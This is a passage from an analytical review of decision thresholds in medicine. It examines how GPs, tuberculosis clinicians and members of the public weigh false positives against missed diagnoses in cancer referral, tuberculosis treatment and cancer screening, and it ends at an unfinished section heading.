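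GPs who rated misses as much worse than false alarms were more likely to refer, but the effect was tiny. Each extra point of difference between the two ratings raised the referral score by 0.004. At that rate, moving a GP one step, such as from "likely" to "highly likely", would take 250 points, but the scale of differences spans only 200, from −100 to +100. By comparison, when the GP's own judgement of the risk was one category higher, such as medium instead of low, the referral score was 0.80 higher.

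The effect still looks small if we consider only how GPs differ from one another. When planning the study, the researchers used *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) to estimate that differences between GPs account for about 12% of the variation in referral answers. If so, the severity ratings explain roughly 6% of those differences.

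The acceptable number of false alarms did not significantly predict referrals, but the evidence against a relationship was inconclusive. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect of a plausible size with how well they fit no effect. It was 0.56, and they treat values between one third and three as inconclusive. They also did not test whether the severity ratings predicted referrals better than the acceptable number did, which can't be inferred from one result being significant and the other not.

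### A sensible median

If a GP means that 33 false alarms are worth accepting for one more cancer found, the cost ratio is 33:1 and the decision threshold is 1/34, or 2.9%. This is very close to the 3% risk on which NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), the national guideline, bases most of its advice on urgent referral. NICE agreed on 3% without measuring anyone's cost ratio. It wanted a threshold below 5% and weighed the expense and clinical downsides of referring more people.

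The GPs' answers clustered around 20, around 50 and near the top of the scale, and the median fell between these clusters. So although the median matches national policy, it doesn't show that GPs know their cost ratio or that their ratios match the policy. Taken literally, the answers of the 34 GPs who chose 90 or more imply a threshold of about 1%. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports that lowering the threshold from 3% to 1% would increase the number of consultations that qualify for urgent investigation in England by 136%.

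The table shows which of the nine patients a GP should refer if the answer is a marginal ratio and the GP trusts QCancer.

| Acceptable false alarms per cancer | Decision threshold | Patients to refer, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 5 |
| 33 | 2.9% | 6 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 7 |
| 90 | 1.1% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 8 |

Every answer from 21 to 46 false alarms per cancer leads to the same six referrals, because no patient had a risk between 2.09% and 4.70%. The vignettes therefore could not distinguish between GPs with moderately different ratios.

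They could separate GPs with very different answers. A GP who answered 95 should refer two more patients than a GP who answered 33. If both used the ends of the referral scale, their average scores would differ by 0.89, or about 0.014 for each additional false alarm accepted. The researchers' Bayes factor assumed an effect of about 0.004. Their robustness check shows that if they had assumed anything above 0.007, the same data would have counted as evidence against an effect. So the results count against the idea that GPs strictly follow their stated number as a marginal ratio, although a weak link remains possible.

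### Gist and exact numbers

Kostopoulou and colleagues explain the mismatch with fuzzy-trace theory, which one of them, the psychologist Valerie Reyna, helped to develop. According to the theory, people store information both verbatim ("the risk is 15%") and as a gist, or basic meaning ("this risk is high"). They usually decide using the simplest gist that lets them choose, even if they know the exact figure. They combine it with a simple value, such as "better safe than sorry". On this account, GPs don't use a number like 33 when they refer patients, so they have to come up with one when a researcher asks.

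In a well-known experiment, people imagine a disease that will kill 600 people. Most choose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but when the same options are described in terms of deaths, most gamble. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* sets out how fuzzy-trace theory explains the switch without assuming that people weigh up the numbers. When the options concern lives saved, people compare "some saved" with "some saved or none saved" and prefer to be sure of saving some. When they concern deaths, people compare "some die" with "some die or none die" and prefer the chance that nobody dies. The theory also predicts that the effect will disappear if the description of the gamble leaves out the outcome in which nobody is saved or nobody dies.

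Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, argues that as people gain experience in a field, they rely more on gist, as opposed to exact numbers. Reyna and Lloyd (2006), in *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk*, compared students and doctors on nine hypothetical heart patients. The more knowledgeable groups used less of the information, were better at telling levels of risk apart, and drew sharper all-or-none distinctions. If this is right, a GP who can't give a meaningful ratio may still make good referral decisions.

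Some of the 2025 results fit the theory. GPs favoured round numbers, and the best predictor among the value questions was a rating, with only four options, of how much a referral benefits patients at a given level of risk. Each step up in that rating went with a 0.30 rise in the referral score. But the researchers matched these ratings to each patient through the GP's own judgement of the risk, so the ratings partly reflected that judgement. Once the researchers accounted for it, the effect halved to 0.15. The severity question is also awkward for the theory, because it used a scale from 0 to 100 and still predicted referrals. To defend the theory, one would have to argue that people can place a gist such as "very bad" on a 100-point scale but cannot turn "worth a lot of false alarms" into a count.

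Studies of antibiotic prescribing suggest that GPs' explicit judgements of risk have similar problems. In *Risk assessment and antibiotic prescribing decisions in children*, GPs read vignettes about children with coughs, and 78% of their prescriptions were unnecessary by their own risk ratings. One explanation the researchers offer is that the ratings did not reflect the GPs' intuitive sense of the risk. *Comparing GPs’ antibiotic prescribing decisions to a clinical prediction rule* found that GPs who rated risk on a sliding scale tended to overestimate it, while those who picked a category both overestimated and underestimated it.

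### Simpler explanations

The mismatch may arise because the two questions describe different false alarms, in which case explaining it doesn't require a theory of memory. The severity question concerns a patient "who should not have been referred", while the other concerns a patient who turns out not to have cancer. A patient with a 9% risk who doesn't have cancer is a false alarm only in the second sense, since the guideline recommends the referral. A GP could strongly disapprove of referrals that break the guideline and not mind at all when a justified referral finds no cancer.

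The question about acceptable numbers also leaves open whether the answer is an average or a marginal ratio. The GPs gave a number of referrals for one diagnosis "via this pathway", which sounds like an average over everyone referred. If so, the answer puts almost no limit on whom a GP can refer. The nine patients' risks add up to about 1.06 expected cancers, so referring all nine would cause about 7.5 false alarms per cancer. Any GP who answered eight or more could refer every patient without contradiction, and we would have no reason to expect a GP who answered 90 to refer more of them than one who answered 20.

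Real referrals also produce far fewer than 33 false alarms per cancer. In *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (2018), Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues divided English practices into high and low by the share of their urgent referrals that found cancer. The dividing line was 8.8%, or about ten false alarms per cancer. The guideline's 3% is the average risk of patients with a given set of symptoms. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues point out in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (2025) that such a group includes people whose own risk is much lower. A GP who arrived at 33 by remembering the guideline may therefore have been thinking of an average.

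A Dutch survey shows the same ambiguity. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (2018), Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues asked 313 GPs how many unnecessary referrals they would accept for each patient with acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. The most common answer, 10 to 25, was chosen by only 26%, while 21% chose 5 to 10 and 19% chose 25 to 50. Most also wanted to miss no more than 1% of cases. Harskamp and colleagues say this would require referring virtually every patient, which they consider too costly. Yet about 5% of patients with acute chest pain have the syndrome, so referring all of them would cause an average of 19 unnecessary referrals per case, which is within the limit of every GP who chose 25 to 50.

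The scale may have weakened the link in the English study. GPs could choose at most 100 false alarms, so one who would accept 300 for one cancer had to give much the same answer as one who would accept 95. The cap also meant that no answer could imply a threshold below 0.99%.

The order of the questions could also have affected the results. All the GPs made their decisions first, so some may have adjusted their severity ratings to fit those decisions. This would make the ratings look like better predictors than they are. Asking about values some weeks before the vignettes would remove the problem. The decisions were also hypothetical, which might weaken any link between values and referrals, but it doesn't explain why one question predicted referrals better than the other.

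### An inclination that lasts from one cancer to another

Some GPs do seem to be consistently more willing than others to refer patients over time. The evidence comes from two earlier studies by the same research group, which used signal detection theory to separate doctors' skill from their willingness to refer. The theory places each patient on a scale of apparent need for referral. Patients who need a referral score higher on average than those who don't, but the two groups overlap, and the doctor refers everyone above some cut-off.

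If $H$ is the share of patients needing referral whom a GP refers, and $FA$ is the share of the others whom the GP refers, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The first measure, $d'$, is the GP's ability to tell the two groups apart. The second, $c$, is the position of the cut-off, and a negative value means that the GP refers readily. In both studies, a patient "needed" referral if their risk was above the guideline threshold, whether or not they had cancer.

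The 2018 study gave 216 GPs 44 vignettes of possible lung cancer. About a year later, Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney (2020), in *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, gave 252 GPs 48 vignettes of possible bowel cancer. Among the 165 GPs who took part in both, $c$ for one cancer correlated at 0.39 with $c$ for the other, so GPs who referred readily for one tended to refer readily for the other. The correlation for $d'$ was only 0.01.

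The contrast may reflect how well the studies measured each trait more than it reflects skill. With 24 bowel vignettes of each kind, chance alone would give $d'$ a standard deviation of roughly 0.38. The observed figure was 0.32, so the GPs may hardly have differed in skill. For $c$, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.19, but the observed figure was 0.50, so the differences in willingness to refer were real.

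In both studies, GPs who were reluctant to refer in the vignettes tended to work at practices where a higher share of urgently referred patients had cancer, as one would expect if those practices referred only the clearer cases. This suggests that their answers bear some relation to real decisions.

A GP's inclination depends on how high the GP believes the risks to be, as well as on how the GP weighs false alarms against missed cancers. It is still the kind of steady difference between doctors that answers to a good question about errors should reflect. In the 2025 study, the severity ratings reflected it slightly, but the researchers detected no link between it and the acceptable number of false alarms. Nobody has yet reported asking GPs for their acceptable number twice, so it is not known whether they would give the same answer again.

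Each GP's position relative to colleagues carried over between the two cancers, but the group as a whole shifted a great deal. The GPs urgently referred 74% of the bowel patients who needed it and 46% of those who did not, compared with 46% and 23% for the lung patients. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that GPs may see a missed bowel cancer as worse because it is more treatable. If so, the ratio at which a GP trades false alarms against missed cases for one cancer cannot be assumed to hold for another.

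## Tuberculosis doctors questioned by several methods

Kostopoulou and colleagues could check the GPs' answers only against each other and against the GPs' own decisions, because no calculation shows how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed cancer. Tuberculosis researchers have tried to make such a calculation for their own field. They ask doctors how bad the two possible errors are, then use the numbers of people who die or fall ill to calculate how much worse one error is than the other for the same decision.

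Doctors must decide whether to treat patients who have symptoms of tuberculosis, such as a cough, fever and weight loss, but whose sputum (the mucus they cough up) tests negative for the bacteria. A negative result doesn't rule the disease out, because examining a smear of sputum under a microscope misses many cases, and even growing the bacteria in a laboratory finds no more than 60% of cases. A false positive here is treating someone who doesn't have tuberculosis, and a false negative is leaving someone who has it untreated. More sensitive molecular tests have been replacing the smear since 2011, but according to *Factors associated with tuberculosis treatment initiation among bacteriologically negative individuals*, doctors still make over a third of diagnoses of tuberculosis of the lungs on clinical grounds after a negative test.

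### Four routes to a cost ratio

Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They had a median age of 28 and three years of experience. The physicians rated how much they would regret each error on a ten-point scale. They also estimated how often untreated tuberculosis and its treatment lead to death or illness, and how severe each illness is. Finally, they compared their regret over a death that followed a wrong decision with their regret over a natural death.

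The first route to a cost ratio is to divide a doctor's rating of a miss by the same doctor's rating of a false alarm. The other three use calculated weights. Leaving regret aside, these are

$$W_{FN} = m_d + i_d\,s_d, \qquad W_{FP} = m_t + i_t\,s_t,$$

where $m$ is the percentage of patients who die, $i$ is the percentage who become ill, and $s$ is the severity of that illness on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1. The subscript $d$ stands for the untreated disease and $t$ for the treatment.

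In the published studies that Sreeramareddy and colleagues used, 55% of untreated patients died and 19% were left ill. The doctors' median severity for that illness was 0.25, so a miss weighs 55 + 19 × 0.25, or about 60. Treatment killed 0.09% of patients and made 5.8% ill, with a median severity of 0.6, so a false alarm weighs about 3.6. The ratio is about 17:1, close to the median of 16:1 across the individual doctors.

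The third route replaces the published percentages with the doctor's own estimates, and the fourth also multiplies by regret. The weights in the table are medians, so dividing them doesn't exactly reproduce the median ratios.

| Route | Weight of a miss | Weight of a false alarm | Median cost ratio | Decision threshold (range for the middle half of doctors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings | 9 | 3 | 3:1 | 25% (16.7–41.7%) |
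| Published data | 59 | 3.5 | 16:1 | 5.9% (3.7–7.7%) |
| Doctors' own estimates | 71 | 1.7 | 33:1 | 2.9% (1.0–8.3%) |
| Own estimates with regret | 252 | 5 | 48:1 | 2.0% (0.75–7.5%) |

These differences would change which patients get treated. Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* that 17% of a group of Ugandan patients with HIV, symptoms of tuberculosis and a negative smear had tuberculosis. A doctor who knew only that figure would treat all of these patients under any of the calculated thresholds, but none of them under the threshold from direct ratings.

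### Where the gaps come from

Part of the gap between 3:1 and 16:1 comes from the scale. A doctor who rates a false alarm at 1 and a miss at 10 has a ratio of 10:1, and rating scales tend to compress large ratios in this way. The interviewers allowed answers above 10, but three quarters of the doctors rated a miss at 10 or less. In India the median rating for a false alarm was 1 and the median ratio was 8:1, so many Indian doctors had little room on the scale to give a higher ratio.

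The scale can't explain the answers from Bangladesh, where the median ratings were 8 for a miss and 4.5 for a false alarm, and the median ratio was only 1.4:1. These doctors could have rated a false alarm much lower. Their ratings may differ from the calculated weights without regret because those weights include only deaths and illness. For the direct ratings, doctors were asked how much they would regret an error, and a doctor may regret any wrong treatment because it is a mistake, even if it rarely does lasting harm.

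The doctors were also wrong about some of the facts. Their median estimate of the risk that treatment kills a patient was 0.7%, about eight times the published figure. This error makes false alarms look worse, so alone it would have made their ratio lower than the one from published data. Their ratio was instead twice as high, because they put the risk of illness from treatment at 1.5%, compared with 5.8% in the published studies. Their median answers give a ratio of about 44:1, and correcting only the estimate of deaths would raise it to about 71:1. The two figures for illness may not be comparable, however, because some of the published studies may have counted side effects that passed quickly. The doctors put the risk of side effects at 10%, then estimated how often these leave the patient ill.

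Even the ratio from published data depends on the doctors' own severity scores. The doctors considered illness caused by treatment more than twice as severe as illness caused by untreated tuberculosis. Sreeramareddy and colleagues suspect that some of them misunderstood the scenario or let regret influence their answers. If both illnesses had a severity of 0.25, the ratio from published data would be about 39:1.

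The severity scores also reversed the order of the countries. On direct ratings, India had the highest ratio, followed by Pakistan at 2:1 and Bangladesh at 1.4:1. With published data, India had the lowest, at 12:1, compared with 19:1 for Pakistan and 22:1 for Bangladesh, because the Indian doctors scored illness from treatment at 0.8 and the others scored it at 0.5. We can't tell how much of this reflects differences between the countries, because the Pakistani doctors had a median of one year's experience and the Bangladeshi doctors nine, and the interviews in India and Pakistan each took place in a single location.

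Including regret raised the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm from 33:1 to 48:1. Counting a natural death as 1, the doctors gave a median of 4 to a death after they had wrongly withheld treatment and 3 to a death caused by treatment that the patient didn't need. The printed formulas apply regret only to illness, but the weights in the table are so large that it must have multiplied deaths too. Multiplying a miss by 4 and a false alarm by 3 raises the ratio by only a third, which accounts for most of the increase.

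### Similar gaps in other countries

In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed all five studies that had estimated a treatment threshold for tuberculosis and found the same pattern. Basinga and colleagues had asked 28 health professionals in Rwanda for the threshold itself, and the median answer was 52.5%, which implies that needless treatment is slightly worse than a missed case. The threshold calculated from the same people's estimates of death and illness was 2.8%, and the threshold from published data was 2.7%.

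In *Weighing Harm in Therapeutic Decisions of Smear-Negative Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Moreira, Bisig and colleagues (2009) asked 81 clinicians in Ecuador, Laos, Nepal and Rwanda to weigh the two errors. The median ratio was 2:1 when the clinicians weighed the errors directly, 64:1 when calculated from their own probabilities, and 30:1 when calculated from published ones. More experienced clinicians did no better at matching the calculation. The clinicians in Laos consistently gave a false positive the maximum rating of 10, which Moreira and colleagues attributed to strict national guidelines that required a positive smear before treatment. If so, the ratings partly measured how bad the clinicians thought it was to break a rule.

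De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may find it worse to cause harm by treating than to allow harm by not treating. This might explain the Rwandan answers, because adding regret and the cost of treatment to the calculation raised the treatment threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. But the South Asian doctors regretted a death after a missed case slightly more than a death from needless treatment, and adding regret lowered their threshold.

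Doctors may also resist low thresholds because they overestimate how many people they would have to treat. Van den Ende, Moreira and Bisoffi (2010), in *Why Are Clinicians Reluctant to Apply Threshold Theory?*, report that doctors in training sessions feared that halving the threshold would double the number of patients treated. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors imagine patients' probabilities of disease as spread evenly. If they were, halving a threshold of 50% would raise the share of patients treated only from 50% to 75%. After a good set of tests, the rise would usually be smaller still, because most patients have either a very low or a very high probability. When the researchers asked 41 people at a research workshop, nearly all of them doctors, to describe this distribution, only two drew it with a peak at each end. A doctor who misjudges the distribution could name a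 high threshold to avoid a large increase in needless treatment that a lower threshold would not cause.

The review also covers a South African study by Boyles and colleagues, who inferred thresholds from decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. For patients in hospital, the threshold was 3.4% if their condition was unstable and 79.6% if it was stable. The participants could also choose to order a test, so the high threshold for stable patients may partly reflect a preference for testing first. A lower threshold for unstable patients makes sense, since they may die before the doctor can reconsider. But the difference is so large that a single trade-off ratio for tuberculosis would be misleading.

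### Distributing 100 points in a group

One way to make sure that doctors consider the same harms is to have them draw up the list together. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, adapted a procedure for reaching consensus called the nominal group technique. It works as follows:

1. Participants write down all the harms of acting when they shouldn't and of failing to act when they should.
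2. The group merges these into a list of separate harms that don't overlap.
3. Each participant rates the importance of every harm, and the group discusses the ratings.
4. Each participant distributes 100 points over the harms.

The number of points a participant gives to the harms of false positives is their decision threshold as a percentage. Someone who gives 40 points to the harms of false positives and 60 to the harms of false negatives has a threshold of 40% and considers a false negative 1.5 times as harmful as a false positive. Unlike the calculations from death rates, this method can include stigma, lost income or the spread of infection.

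Jacobs and colleagues questioned 95 postgraduate students, most of them doctors, in seven groups. Four groups considered whether to treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis, which requires longer and possibly more toxic treatment than the ordinary kind. In some sessions, the students also decided what to do in a series of vignettes. The researchers used these decisions to estimate the probability at which the students were as likely to act as not.

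| Decision | Group weighing | Weighing repeated | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis, first group | 50.9% | – | 35.9% |
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis, second group | 50.1% | – | – |
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis, third group | 60.7% | 51.8% | 36.1% (with fourth group) |
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis, fourth group | 53.1% | – | 36.1% (with third group) |
| Switching HIV treatment, first group | 24.3% | – | – |
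| Switching HIV treatment, second group | 45.6% | 41.5% | – |
| Isolating a possible COVID-19 case | 43.3% | – | 24.3% |

For drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups' averages were within about three percentage points of one another, but individuals differed much more. The confidence interval for the first group implies a standard deviation of roughly 16 points among its 19 members, so one member could easily have considered a miss twice as bad as needless treatment while another thought the opposite. The students always said they would accept their group's average for use in a real programme, but Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that some may have agreed to please the facilitators.

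When the third group's eight members weighed the harms again, their threshold fell by nine points. On average, they had first considered needless treatment clearly worse than a miss, but now considered the two about equally bad. This brought them closer to the other groups, whose results they did not know. However, they repeated the exercise in the same session, after seeing their first results, so the change shows how far people revise their answers after feedback, not whether they would give the same answer a month later.

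The two HIV groups differed by more than 20 points at the first weighing, perhaps because of the lists of harms they drew up. The first group listed four harms of switching treatment needlessly and seven of failing to switch, while the second listed seven and six. If everyone had spread their points evenly over the list, the thresholds would have been 36% and 54%, a gap of almost 18 points. Jacobs and colleagues also suspect that a longer list of false-positive harms would have raised the first group's threshold. During the discussions, they noticed that participants argued strongly for avoiding deaths even when a wrong decision was unlikely to cause one, although the points should reflect how probable a harm is as well as how severe.

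### The same professionals, two methods

Keter, Van Heerden and colleagues tried the method on working doctors, nurses and programme managers in South Africa and Lesotho (*Estimation of therapeutic threshold for tuberculosis using adapted nominal group technique*, 2025). Of the 138 participants, 115 completed both a group session and a set of vignettes. Participants considered stable patients who come to a clinic and people whom health workers find through community screening.

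For clinic patients, group weighing gave a threshold of 37.7% and the vignettes gave 27.7%, which imply that a false negative is 1.7 and 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. For community screening, the two methods gave similar thresholds of 38.2% and 37.7%. Keter and colleagues conclude that group weighing produces a reliable estimate. The agreement on community screening is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants always weighed the community harms straight after the clinic harms and may have repeated much the same numbers. Only the vignettes showed the expected difference between the two settings, with participants less ready to treat people who had not sought care.

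The order of discussion may also have affected the thresholds. In groups that discussed the harms of needless treatment first, the adjusted threshold was 40.1% for the clinic and 42.1% for the community. In groups that discussed missed cases first, it was 33.0% and 32.3%. Keter and colleagues report no significant differences between subgroups after adjustment, but the two 95% intervals for the community do not overlap in the unadjusted results.

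The vignette results depend even more on an assumption about what the participants believed. To estimate the thresholds, Keter and colleagues used probabilities of tuberculosis that experts had assigned to each patient. The participants' own estimates were usually far higher. For one clinic patient, the experts put the probability at 2% and the participants at 47%. With the participants' probabilities, the clinic threshold rises from 27.7% to 62.1%. The same treatment decisions can therefore imply that a miss is 2.6 or 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on whose probabilities are used. Keter and colleagues point out that participants may have inflated their probabilities to justify treating, in which case 62.1% is an upper limit on the threshold.

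### Whether the calculation is a fair standard

Moreira and colleagues concluded that clinicians estimate probabilities accurately but fail to use them in their decisions. This assumes that the calculation includes everything that matters, but De Rooij and colleagues argue that it leaves out the strain that overtreatment puts on poor health systems and the danger of missing another illness. Singini, Sanjase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical diagnosis of TB*, show that the danger of missing another illness is real. They re-examined patients in Zambia whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive test. Of the 222 whose repeat test still found no tuberculosis, 46% had abnormal chest X-rays that did not look like tuberculosis, probably because of other lung diseases.

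But these omitted harms would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. In the calculation from published data, a miss weighs about 60 and a false alarm 3.6, on a scale where certain death is 100. A false alarm would have to weigh about 20 for the ratio to fall to the doctors' 3:1, so the omitted harms of one needless course of treatment would have to be as bad as a 16% chance of dying. They would have to be as bad as a 62% chance of dying to reach the Rwandan threshold of 52.5%.

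A better explanation may be that the calculation exaggerates the harm of waiting. Its 55% mortality applies to patients who are never treated, but a doctor who decides against treatment today can often see the patient again. Keter and colleagues make this point about community screening. Suppose, as an illustration, that nine out of ten missed patients came back in time to recover fully. A miss would then weigh about 6 instead of 60, the cost ratio would be 1.7:1, and the threshold would be 37%. A doctor who answers 2:1 or 3:1 for a stable patient could therefore be reasoning well. The chance of a return visit would also explain why the South African thresholds were so much lower for unstable patients, who may not survive to make one.

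All of these calculated weights also omit the people whom an untreated patient infects, which shifts the weights in the opposite direction. *Do no harm* (Houben, Veeken and colleagues, 2025) included them in a calculation for community screening with a molecular test. It measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one lost year of healthy life. Treating a person with tuberculosis averted 11.6 of these years, and treating a person without it added 0.009, or about three days. The ratio is over 1,200:1, although combining the extremes of the two estimates' ranges would give anything from about 60:1 to more than 4,000:1. The calculation left out stigma and the sometimes ruinous cost of treatment to patients, because nobody had converted these into life years.

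The calculated ratio can also change when the doctors' answers do not. *Weighing Harm in Therapeutic Decisions in Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Moreira, Bisig and colleagues, 2007), an earlier conference report on the same 81 clinicians, gave the ratio from published data as 97:1. The final paper gave it as 30:1, although the clinicians' direct ratio was 2:1 in both. A calculation this sensitive to its inputs can expose a large error, such as requiring 50% certainty before treating a patient who will otherwise die, but it can't show that 3:1 is wrong for a stable patient who will return in two weeks.

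## Patients and the public on false alarms in cancer screening

Cancer screening tests people without symptoms, so members of the public can judge errors they might suffer themselves, whereas the tuberculosis doctors were judging errors that would happen to other people. Several research teams have tried to find out how many false positives people would accept to avoid one death or find one cancer. The answers range from about 27 to more than 10,000.

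### A direct question about mammograms

*US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) reports on a questionnaire posted to 800 American women in 1997 and analyses the replies of 479 who had never had breast cancer. Asked how many false positives would be acceptable for each life saved, 63% of these women would tolerate 500 or more, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the real number at between 30 and 200, because screening 1,000 women for ten to twelve years saves two to six lives and gives 200 to 400 women a false alarm.

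If screening 1,000 women saves two lives, mammography could give false alarms to at most about 500 women per life saved, even if every woman screened had one. Someone who says she would tolerate 10,000 is accepting a programme that saves at most one life for every 10,000 women it falsely alarms. She may mean that number literally, or she may mean that she would accept any number of false alarms to save a life.

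The women knew that false alarms happen. Their median guess at the chance of a false alarm over ten years of screening was 20%, close to the published 19% for false alarms that lead to a biopsy. They were somewhat optimistic about the benefit. The most common belief was that mammography halves the risk of dying of breast cancer, when the best evidence at the time suggested that it cuts the risk by a third. The 76 women who had been through a biopsy that found no cancer were just as tolerant of false alarms as the rest, and 39% of them would accept 10,000 or more.

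But 92% of all the women believed that mammography could not harm a woman without breast cancer, and 62% did not want to consider false positives at all when deciding about screening. Someone who believes false alarms are harmless has no reason to limit their number, and could answer 10,000 as reasonably as any other number.

### Calculating a rate from choices

A discrete choice experiment infers people's trade-offs from the options they choose, rather than asking them for a number. Sicsic, Pelletier-Fleury and Moumjid (2018), in *Women's benefits and harms trade-offs in breast cancer screening*, asked 812 French women aged 40 to 74 to make eight choices each, between two imaginary screening programmes and no screening. The programmes differed in seven features, such as cost and travel time. Three of the features were the numbers of women out of 1,000 who would die of breast cancer, who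 would have a false positive leading to an invasive examination such as a biopsy, and who would be treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them (overdiagnosis).

The analysis assumes that each programme has a value $V$, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and that women usually choose the programme with the higher value. When only two programmes are compared, the chance of choosing A over B is

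$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}.$$

A computer finds the weights that make the women's choices most probable. In the French results, each extra death lowered a programme's value by 0.1048 and each extra false positive by 0.0022.

Suppose two screening programmes differ only in that A has 15 deaths and 200 false positives, while B has 20 deaths and 50 false positives. A gains 5 × 0.1048 = 0.524 for its five fewer deaths and loses 150 × 0.0022 = 0.330 for its 150 extra false positives. The difference is 0.194, so the formula predicts that 55% of women would choose A. They would split evenly if A caused 238 more false positives than B, because 238 × 0.0022 is also 0.524. That is about 48 false positives per death avoided, which equals the ratio of the two weights (0.1048 / 0.0022).

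Random answers from some women would shrink both weights and leave the ratio roughly the same. But if a woman ignores the row of false positives, only that weight shrinks, which raises the ratio and makes her seem more tolerant of false positives. The weight on false positives was also small and uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.0007 to 0.0036. Dividing the weight on deaths avoided by the two ends of that interval would give 150 and 29 false positives per death avoided, although Sicsic and colleagues report a narrower interval of 25 to 71 for the ratio itself. When they allowed the ratio to differ between women, the median was 27, and they estimated that 95% of women were between 7 and 127.

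These ratios describe choices between programmes, so they are weak evidence of whether a woman would accept screening at all. The model has a separate term for a general leaning towards screening, which averaged 9.43. That has the same effect in the model as avoiding 90 deaths per 1,000 women, although only 30 would die without screening. Sicsic and colleagues calculate that just 29% of women would accept a programme with 50 false positives per death avoided, but their calculation omits this leaning. Even 200 false positives would lower a programme's value by only 0.44, and the model implies that about 88% of women had a leaning larger than 0.44.

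Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, used the same method with 250 women in England and Wales. No existing test reduces deaths from ovarian cancer, so the tests were imaginary. The women read that a false positive would lead to further, often invasive, tests and that about 3% of those affected would have unnecessary surgery. The weights were 0.14 for a death and 0.000681 for a false positive, which gives 205 false positives per death avoided. These women were less committed to screening than the French women. They chose no screening in 929 of their 3,000 choices, or 31%. (The paper gives 10%, apparently because it counts each of the three options in a choice separately.)

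The newest experiment, *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,018 British participants about screening for an unnamed cancer. The researchers don't calculate a trade-off rate, but their results imply that people recruited mainly through a healthcare network would accept about 130 false positives per death avoided, and people in a more general sample about 155.

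### Raising the number until people switch

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* compared two versions of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, and varied only the number of false positives. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and correctly cleared 95% of healthy people. An imaginary "enhanced" scan found 95% of cancers, or one more than the standard scan among 5,000 people, ten of whom have cancer. Participants first saw the enhanced scan with no extra false positives, to check that they understood the task. In the other questions, shown in random order, it caused between 250 and 4,250 extra false positives. The researchers looked for each person's tipping point, the highest number of extra false positives at which the enhanced scan still seemed worthwhile.

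The analysis covered answers from 72 patients over 55 attending hospital for unrelated scans, and from 50 professionals, including surgeons, radiographers and nurses. An interviewer showed the patients a laptop presentation explaining that a false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy and that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. Each question showed the possible outcomes as 5,000 coloured tally marks.

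The median professional would accept up to 1,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, and the median patient up to 4,250. If each false positive leads to a colonoscopy, and one in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel, the professionals' limit means two or three perforations for each extra cancer found, and the patients' limit eight or nine.

In a pilot, some people accepted every number of false positives offered, so the researchers added "stress slides", which repeated the potential harms to anyone who accepted the maximum. About a third of those who saw the slides for cancer then changed their minds, and the researchers recorded their tipping point as the maximum. Another 30 people, 27 of them patients, still accepted the maximum. The slides could only push people towards accepting fewer false positives, because those who turned down the enhanced scan at 250 false positives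 saw no reminder of the harm a missed cancer can do.

The same people also considered polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The enhanced scan again found ten percentage points more of them. Because a quarter of people have polyps, this meant finding them in 125 more people per 5,000, compared with one more person for cancer.

| | Fall in specificity accepted (percentage points) | Extra false positives per extra case found |
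|---|---|---|
| Patients, cancer | 85 | 4,250 |
| Professionals, cancer | 25 | 1,250 |
| Patients, polyps | 55 | 16.5 |
| Professionals, polyps | 15 | 4.5 |

(The paper gives 22 and 6 for polyps, which would be correct only if none of the 5,000 people had polyps.)

Taken literally, the last column means that both groups value finding a cancer more than 250 times as much as finding a polyp. That is possible, but the first column suggests a simpler explanation. People accepted falls in specificity that were less than twice as large for cancer as for polyps, so they may have been comparing percentages and paying little attention to how many people the percentages stood for.

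Their answers about money had the same pattern. The median participant would pay £201 to £500 for a scan that found ten percentage points more of the cancers with no extra false positives, and £101 to £200 for one that did the same for polyps. That comes to at least £1 million per extra cancer but £4,000 to £8,000 per extra polyp. If people were responding to percentages, the ratios of 1,250 and 4,250 depend heavily on the 0.2% prevalence that the researchers chose. At a prevalence of 1%, the same falls in specificity would give ratios of about 250 and 840.

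### People who accept any number

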